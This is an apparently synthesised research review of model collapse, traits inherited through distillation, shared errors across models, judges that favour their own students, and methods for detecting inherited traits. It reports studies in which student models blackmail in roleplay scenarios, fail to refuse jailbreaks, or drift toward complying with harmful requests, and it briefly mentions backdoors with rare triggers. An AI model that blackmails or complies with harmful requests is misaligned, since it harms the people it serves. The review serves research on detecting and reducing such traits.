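In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models on data in which the trait was visible. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". Each model then answered everyday questions, and the next model was trained on its answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a chain as amplifying if the score rose at least 15 points above the first model's by the fourth cycle or later.

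When each cycle applied SFT to a fresh copy of the model, traits mostly held steady or decayed. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles. The superstitious trait grew when the team created the first model with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers in each later cycle, but it decayed almost to nothing when they started with 26 examples. The team repeated the run in which it grew ten times, using the same first model and different random seeds, and the trait never grew again. When models trained on whole documents instead of answers, a trait grew in 12 of 270 chains.

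A standard model of learning explains why the amount of data matters. Suppose a student's starting tendency counts as much as $m$ examples and it trains on $N$ answers from its teacher. Its expected rate of the trait is then

$$s = w\,t + (1-w)\,b, \qquad w = \frac{N}{N+m},$$

so $w$ is the retained share. If $m$ is 50, the student keeps 38% of the excess with 30 answers and 95% with 1,000. Small samples are also erratic, and a chain that happens to draw a few extreme answers can run away in one direction, which may be what happened in the rare cases of growth.

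Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, the expectations they start with. For language models, that would mean a founder's unusual trait fades while the base model's leanings come to dominate. Fine-tuning isn't Bayesian inference, so the theorem is only a guide. It may help explain a result in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which measured the gap between genders in how well models identify people's occupations from their biographies. The gap generally widened over generations of synthetic text, before scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly. In models trained on human-written text, it stayed at roughly 11 to 13.

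Roe and colleagues found dependable growth under one method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer $y^+$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

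The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights and also used them as the reference, so both logarithms are zero at the start of every cycle. The loss therefore pushes the model further from the initial one no matter how far it has already moved. SFT, by contrast, stops changing the student once the student matches its teacher.

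When the team restarted each DPO cycle from the initial model, the growth mostly vanished. The one exception stopped growing after the second cycle. Growth usually made the writing worse, too. Under SFT, the superstitious model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis. Under continual DPO, the sentences became very short, but the answers often remained coherent, so this drift would be easier to overlook.

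Selection can do the same without DPO, and over several rounds even a preference too weak to notice in a single round can make a trait dominant. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers are playful, reviewers keep playful answers twice as often as plain ones, and each new model copies the kept answers perfectly. The odds of a playful answer double every generation, so the share of playful answers rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78% after five generations.

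Harmful behaviour can grow even when nobody selects for it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that initially safe models became more compliant with harmful requests when each version was the teacher for the next.

### Why the range of outputs narrows

*Model collapse* is the progressive loss of quality or variety in models that train on their predecessors' outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. It happens mainly because rare outputs drop out of finite samples.

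Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 answers, and a student trains on 10,000 of them. The chance that none of those answers contains the phrase is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. A student that matched its data exactly would then never write the phrase, and no later student could learn it. If the phrase does appear, it may be in one answer or in three, and the student would pass it on at that new frequency. Real language models give every token some probability, so a lost phrase can still reappear.

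In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out how fast words disappear when each model learns only word frequencies. Their formula gives a word that appeared once in a large original text about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. The chance is 82% for a word that appeared ten times and practically 100% for one that appeared a hundred times. Averaged over many chains of models, a word's frequency doesn't change, but in any single chain it drifts until the word is lost or is the only one left.

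A normal distribution shows the same loss as a shrinking spread. Draw $n$ values from a distribution with variance $\sigma_k^2$, fit a new normal distribution using their mean and their average squared distance from it, and repeat. The sample's own mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so the squared distances come out slightly too small:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{k+1}^2 \mid \sigma_k^2\big] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_k^2.$$

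With 10 values per generation, the expected variance after ten generations is 35% of the original. With 1,000 values it is 99%.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in every chain still shrinks to zero. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. If the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half, the average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave only 75% of it. A few chains with very large variances keep the average up while the variance in a typical chain shrinks toward zero.

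The spread takes roughly $n$ generations to disappear, so at the scale of modern training data, finite samples alone would reduce it very slowly. Lowering the sampling temperature can reduce it much faster. A temperature of $T$ multiplies a normal distribution's variance by $T$ each generation, so at $T=0.8$, 33% of the variance remains after five generations, even with unlimited samples. Developers often sample below temperature 1 to get more reliable answers.

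### Keeping the earlier data

These calculations assume that each generation's data replace the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if developers keep the original data and add each new batch to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the original data were synthetic. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell.

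Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the benefit. To test this, the team trained some models on equally large sets of only synthetic stories. These models' error still grew, though more slowly.

The team also proved the result for linear regression. When data accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its random errors shift the fitted line by about $1/i$ as much as they otherwise would and add about $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of $1/i^2$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

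| Training data for each new model | Error after 1 fit | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only, fixed size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's outputs only, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus every batch so far (upper bound) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

(The table gives the sums that set the growth, with the first fit's error as the unit.)

Variety can shrink even when error stays bounded. Image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still varied major features such as gender, but they seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Their error also kept rising slowly. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that found eight. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit, while Suresh and colleagues use it to mean a spread that shrinks to zero. Avoiding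 both might not be enough for someone who wants a model to keep producing unusual faces.

Later theoretical work examines how much real data such a mixture needs. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), each new batch mixes real values with values drawn from the latest fitted normal distribution, and the fit uses everything collected so far without separating the two. The paper derives the condition that determines whether a chain collapses or stays stable, and a chain can remain stable even as real data vanish. But this result, like the regression proof, concerns models far simpler than a language model.

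### Filtering and verification

Developers can also select which synthetic texts to keep. Selection helps only if it brings in information the model lacks or protects rare material, and an ordinary quality filter may do neither. *No Model Required* (2026) compared two filters in repeated fine-tuning. One kept texts to which the model assigned low probability, and the other measured variety from the text alone. Only the second preserved the diversity of the outputs. The paper also cites earlier work in which a filter for linguistic acceptability made collapse worse, perhaps because such a filter removes unusual writing first.

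Guo and colleagues tested the effect of selecting training passages over ten generations of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with 50,000 passages per generation. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. Without a filter, this score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages didn't prevent the decline, but keeping the 70% that scored best on question answering, consistency and summarization did. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored the passages, so each round drew on knowledge from outside the chain of models. The experiment had only five runs per condition and needs replication.

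Verification, such as running a program or checking a mathematical answer, is a stricter kind of selection. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, training on a verified subset can greatly outperform training on unverified synthetic data, and in some settings even on the full human-written dataset. Checking for correctness doesn't ensure variety, because a checker will accept the same correct solution a thousand times. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that verification changes where collapse leads, since the data drift toward whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes. How far the data end up from the truth then depends on how good the verifier is, which developers can at least measure.

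Human reviewers can narrow a model in the same way if they all want the same thing, as in the example of playful answers. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) shows mathematically that selecting outputs by several conflicting preferences leads to a compromise between them instead of a single kind of output. *From Collapse to Improvement* (February 2026) noted that nobody had thoroughly evaluated how well filtering and curation prevent collapse.

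### How developers' pipelines differ from closed loops

A closed loop has one model, no new human text and no outside check. Developers' pipelines usually meet none of these conditions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably adding both human and machine text each time. Olmo 3 Think, for example, had a newly pretrained base model, teachers from other companies and tests for some of its programming answers. Pretraining a new base model discards much of what an earlier generation learned, and teachers from different companies are unlikely to forget exactly the same things.

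However, the long-run result is harder to predict when models train on each other's outputs. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that much of this exchange is unintentional, because models' outputs end up in other models' training data. In a mathematical analysis of such exchanges, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) found that more human selection doesn't always bring a model closer to people's preferences, although it always does for a model in isolation.

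Many models are also made by further training an existing model's weights, so a trait doesn't have to be learned again through imitation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two students of R1. All twelve still resembled R1 more than the students had before distillation. In thirteen published training histories, resemblance to the teacher appeared immediately after distillation and persisted at every later checkpoint. The retained-share calculation, which predicts steady fading, doesn't apply to these models because none of them restarted from an untrained starting point.

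OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best public account of a trait growing in a commercial pipeline. It describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins and other creatures as metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In reinforcement learning, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

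The habit then spread to training answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with it. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which rewarded answers become training data and strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality.

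It isn't clear how much of that last increase came from the reused answers. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train one version without the reward and another without the goblin-filled answers, but it reports no such test. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data.

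## Do models with a common ancestor or teacher stay alike when their fine-tuning data differ?

Different developers often fine-tune the same base model on different data, or train different base models on answers from the same teacher. The resulting models usually remain similar, but changing a small part of the data can make closely related models behave very differently in one respect. Similarity is also poor evidence of a common ancestor or teacher, because models from competing companies make many of the same mistakes.

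### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of similarity between two models is how often they choose the same answer on a multiple-choice test. It overstates the similarity of accurate models, because models that are usually right usually agree.

Suppose each question has four options, and one model answers 80% of them correctly and the other 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and they pick the same wrong option a third of the time, which adds 2%. They would therefore agree on 58% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, the chance-corrected agreement is

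$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.29.$$

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. These two models differ in accuracy by ten points, so they must disagree on at least 10% of the questions, and their highest possible score is 0.76.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use this correction in a measure they call CAPA. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and CAPA doesn't. CAPA also replaces each model's chosen answer with the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ that the two models give to each option $o$. The observed agreement over a set of questions $D$ is then

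$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

which is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can give two identical models a score of 0. If a model always gives the correct option a probability of 70% and each of the three others 10%, two copies of it would agree 52% of the time, which is exactly the chance level for two models with 70% accuracy. CAPA therefore depends on how confident the models are as well as on how alike they are. Goel and colleagues found the same trends with other measures, so confidence probably doesn't explain their main results.

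### Shared mistakes across companies

Another way to exclude agreement on correct answers is to look only at questions both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
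| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. But people who write exams usually include a plausible wrong answer, and unrelated models would often choose it, so some of the gap comes from the questions.

Kim and colleagues also tested which features of a pair of models predicted agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and having the same architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than two average models. On HELM, the accuracy effect was 13.5 points and the effect of a shared company was 2.2. None of these features measures descent directly, since two developers can train the same architecture from scratch.

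A few pairs of models agree too closely for any of this to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, differing on about four of some 3,100. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Shared weights or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records would explain the match much better than similar training data.

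Goel and colleagues found the same link in 130 models. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy, and the trend was steeper in chat models than in base models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared only models from different developers, so that distillation and continued training wouldn't inflate the result. Excluding same-developer pairs only partly works, because different companies can train on the same teacher's answers.

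Errors in the answer key could partly explain why better models make more similar mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models with independent mistakes each know the true answer 60% of the time. When the key marks both models wrong, they would give the same answer 36% of the time, hardly more than chance. If they each knew the true answer 95% of the time, that figure would rise to 89%, because most of their supposed shared mistakes would be questions that both got right. Key errors can't account for much of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, since even Llama 3.1 70B answered only 51% of the harder benchmark's questions correctly. They would matter more for today's strongest models.

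*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so any two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The correlation would be lower for skilled forecasters, but not zero, so the raw correlations are weak evidence that the three models make similar forecasts.

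A question with no known answer avoids both problems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models estimated that risk, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts' answers don't cluster like this. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released later, so newer models agree more closely. This is direct evidence that models are becoming more alike, but only on one question. The models may simply have learned a round number that people often quote.

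### Answers to open-ended questions

Chat users mostly ask for text rather than a choice among four options. To compare two texts, researchers use a separate model to turn each into a vector, called an *embedding*, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Texts with similar content score close to 1.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and reported detailed results for 25 models. Answers from two different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different prompts. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes but don't test either.

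Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with different prompts is far too easy, because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore took pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so models at the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues report may be no more alike than these pairs.

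Some similarity remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. But the 61.2% comes from an experiment on how much each model repeats itself, so it is better evidence of repetition within a model than of similarity between models.

A different count in *Artificial Hivemind* measures likeness between models. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers and took the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. It would be 1 if no two models' answers overlapped. Eight falls between these, so the models' answers evidently have a good deal in common but still differ from one model to another.

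It's harder to say whether models are more alike than people. In a new test with 15 models from three companies, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time involved a river. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, so the models could have learned it from human writing without any common teacher. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were.

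### Family trees from outputs

If related models give similar answers, it should be possible to work backwards from answers to relationships. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried this with a method from population genetics. They gave each model 128 unfinished lines of mathematics, collected 32 short continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is how often the first model continues line $g$ with $a$, the similarity of two models is

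$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \,\sum_{g,a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}, \qquad \text{distance} = -\log S.$$

For example, if one model continues a single line with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, and another continues it with "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40%, $S$ is 0.94 and the distance is 0.06. A standard algorithm then arranges the models in a tree whose branch lengths reflect these distances.

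Yax and colleagues first tested the method on descendants of Mistral 7B with published histories. The method recovered the true tree from the outputs of the five models at the ends of the branches. When they used lines of code instead of mathematics, it found the right branches but misplaced the root. It mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models with their known families.

It also mixed up OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models, which different organisations pretrained separately. All of them were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, so two models can look related because they were trained on the same pages. A tree also gives each model a single line of ancestors, which doesn't suit a model like Olmo 3 Think, whose weights come from one source and whose training answers come from several others.

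### Judges that favour related models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a judge that resembles the model it grades may be too generous. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65.

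A judge that would make the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct, even if it doesn't favor a familiar style. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company.

Style matters when judges choose the better of two answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one base model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B to the same 30,000 prompts. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. The team's score measures how much two judges each favor their own student. If both judges prefer their own student 60% of the time, the score is 20%, and if they agree on how often each student wins, it is 0.

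The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students. Li and colleagues repeated the test with judges that were not the students' teachers to see how close the relationship has to be.

| Relationship between the judge and the student's teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
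| Same company and model series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

Judges favoured the students of their students almost as much as their own students, so whatever they respond to persists through two rounds of imitation. When asked, the judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers. But a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a later version of the test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

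The bias toward a judge's own students was small or absent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, at −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. These two teachers may write too similarly for either judge to tell the difference, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Separating the possible causes

Studies of existing models can only show which features go together. A more accurate model is often newer and larger, and it may have been trained on more of the same web text and gone through similar *post-training* (the fine-tuning and other stages that follow pretraining). A regression can adjust for recorded features, such as company and size, but not for an undisclosed teacher. To separate the causes, researchers have to train models that share one feature and differ in another.

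Experiments of this kind suggest that a student's writing style depends more on its teacher than on its base model. Sun and colleagues' classifier easily told apart two Qwen students of different teachers, but it did little better than chance at telling apart Llama and Gemma students of the same teacher. The three students in *Preference Leakage* also shared their starting weights and prompts, yet a classifier could still distinguish them by the styles they had learned from their different teachers.

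The finished base model can matter more for other behaviour. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the pattern of prompts that models failed to refuse correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models that shared only their pretraining data, and 0.779 between models that shared neither. Sharing the finished weights therefore raised the correlation far more than sharing the pretraining data did. But all the models had the same post-training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the likeness would survive different fine-tuning. Much of the likeness must also come from things all the models had in common, such as the post-training and the difficulty of particular prompts, since even the least related models correlated at 0.779.

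These results also weaken the case for shared web data as the main cause, at least for refusals, but they don't rule it out, because different collections of web text can contain many of the same pages. The effects of similar post-training and greater accuracy are even harder to separate. Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend in chat models, which suggests that post-training contributes. But chat models differ from base models in other ways, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to have established a cause.

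A fuller experiment would cross two base models with two teachers and two sets of prompts, which gives eight students. Pairs that share only a base model, only a teacher or only their prompts would show how much each factor contributes, on the same scale. Researchers would also need to subtract each base model's behaviour before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, which compares each fine-tuned model with its own starting point on identical prompts. It measures eight behaviours separately, so two students could be alike in one and far apart in another.

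### When relatives diverge

The sharpest differences between closely related models come from the experiments on hereditary traits. Two of Conmy's Nemotron students differed only in which model had answered the few roleplay prompts, yet one blackmailed about three times as often as the other. An overall similarity score could easily miss this difference, because the two students would answer most ordinary questions similarly.

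Preferences may diverge even more after separate post-training. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, two models with the same base weights. Their preferences among 15 outcomes correlated at 0.05. Llama's preferences correlated at 0.60 with DeepSeek's and 0.57 with GPT's, although neither model shares Llama's weights.

This comparison is good evidence that shared weights don't guarantee shared preferences, but not that related models are less alike than unrelated ones. Hermes gave a usable answer only 37.1% of the time, and its preferences didn't correlate above 0.26 with any other model's. With just 15 outcomes, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

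Whether a common ancestor can still be detected may depend on what the models inherited from it. The twelve models that other developers made from two students of R1 all kept some resemblance to R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* reports that the further training didn't consistently strengthen this resemblance. Seven of the twelve resembled R1 more than their immediate parent did on one set of prompts, but only three did on another.

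Skill at an ancestor's task seems to be less durable. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) examined five trees of models, each fine-tuned from the one above it. On new examples, most models still fitted their own fine-tuning task better than the model at the start of the comparison did, but the advantage on their ancestors' tasks didn't reliably last. R1's way of reasoning appears in every answer, and more training on reasoning may change it little, whereas training on a new task can overwrite skill at an old one.

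## How can an inherited trait be detected and reduced?

Developers have to test for each trait separately, because two student models can resemble each other closely and still differ a great deal in one trait. A test can easily give the wrong result unless it includes a control student, several training runs and more than one kind of question. Several remedies reduce hidden transfer in experiments, but most do little about traits that pass through ordinary prose.

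### Testing for inheritance

A developer starts by asking the teacher and the untrained student the same questions to measure the trait in each. The untrained student's rate also indicates how much the trait may drift without being inherited. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics solutions or number lists from teachers with no favourite animal. The more probable an animal was before training, the more its probability fluctuated during training, with a correlation of 0.83 for mathematics solutions and 0.87 for number lists. A small rise in how often a student mentions cats is therefore weak evidence of inheritance if it already mentioned them often.

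Next, the developer trains the student on the teacher's answers and a control student on a trait-free teacher's answers to the same prompts. Both should use the training settings planned for the final model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with rank-1 LoRA. A trial with LoRA could therefore exaggerate the risk of full fine-tuning. A small trial with full fine-tuning could also miss a risk that appears at scale, because the preference transferred strongly with 500,000 lists.

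The developer then repeats the whole procedure with different random seeds, for generating the answers as well as for training on them.

The final evaluation should include contexts both similar to and different from the training data. A student may show a trait only when given the system prompt used in its training, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* found that using the same longer prompt in training and testing made the effect much stronger. Direct questions can also miss a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. The team recommends asking both kinds of question.

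The team also measured the probability of the animal's name after an opening such as "My favorite animal is the". This probability rose before the sampled answers changed, so it can give an early warning. This measurement doesn't work for a trait like blackmail, which no single word represents.

Testing only at the end of training is also risky, because some preferences in Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments rose sharply and then faded. But a developer who tests many checkpoints and reports the highest rate will sometimes find a trait by chance, so the control students' highest rate needs to be chosen from their checkpoints in the same way.

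### How many tests and training runs are enough?

Suppose a control student shows a trait in 5% of 150 tests, and the student of the trait teacher shows it in 26%. These are close to Nemotron's blackmail rates before and after it learned from Gemma. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{150} + \frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{150}} \approx 0.040.$$

The difference is 21 percentage points with a standard error of 4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 29 points. Random variation in the sampled answers can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

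However, this calculation compares two particular students, and training either of them again would give a somewhat different rate. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true rate between training runs, $R$ the number of runs in each group and $n$ the number of tests per run. With rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{R} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{Rn}}.$$

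The table assumes that $\tau$ is 5 points in both groups.

| Training runs per group | Tests per run | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 150 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 150 | 2.6 |

Running ten times as many tests on the same two students barely reduces the error, while adding two training runs per group cuts it by over 40%. With only three runs per group, the developer has to estimate $\tau$ from very little data, so a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of 2. In this example, the interval runs from roughly 8 to 34 points.

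The three Nemotron students blackmailed in 21% to 31% of tests, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Sampling 150 answers would by itself produce a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, so the students may differ only a little, but three are too few to tell.

The calculation also treats the tests as independent. Twenty answers to each of 50 questions carry less information than answers to 1,000 different questions, and 150 runs of one blackmail scenario are weak evidence about other scenarios.

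If a student shows a trait in none of 150 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 2%, which would mean up to 20,000 incidents in a million conversations. Tests can also give false alarms. A developer who checks for 20 traits that are all absent, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about one.

### Finding a trait nobody thought to test for

This procedure works only for a trait that someone has thought to measure. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can sometimes reveal others.

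Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then identified the tokens that each averaged difference corresponds to. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated what it had learned. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used the results to guess what the model had trained on.

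With at most five questions, the investigator identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 test models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, with 50 questions. One of the 33 was a Qwen student that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number lists, and the investigator found this preference without asking any questions. This is a single case, and the team chose it because no other open model reliably showed a preference learned in this way.

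The method works much less well when the training data are varied. For models trained to believe false facts, adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Gemini's and Olmo 3's SFT data cover a wide range of subjects, so the method could easily miss these models' hereditary traits.

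*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* looks for the trait in the weights. A single teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The tasks require different skills, so the changes in the weights that encode skill should vary from one copy to another. The teacher's trait should leave nearly the same change in every copy. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary together, the method, called STIFLE, estimates the trait's direction as

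$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 in the trait's direction, and by 2, 10, 2 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, but the variance is 0.01 for the trait and 16 for the skill. The two movements are uncorrelated, so multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. The result is 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

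A developer can then exaggerate that direction to see what the trait is, or remove it from the student. In tests with animal preferences, the method recovered the preference without a description of what to look for, and removing the direction barely affected task performance. The method requires one training run per dataset.

The method always produces some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result. A harmless habit, such as a preference for long sentences, could be just as consistent across datasets as a dangerous one. The paper argues that an inconsistent trait matters less because students don't reliably inherit it. That seems too optimistic for a backdoor, which can do harm even if it appears only after a rare trigger.

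### Finding the teacher

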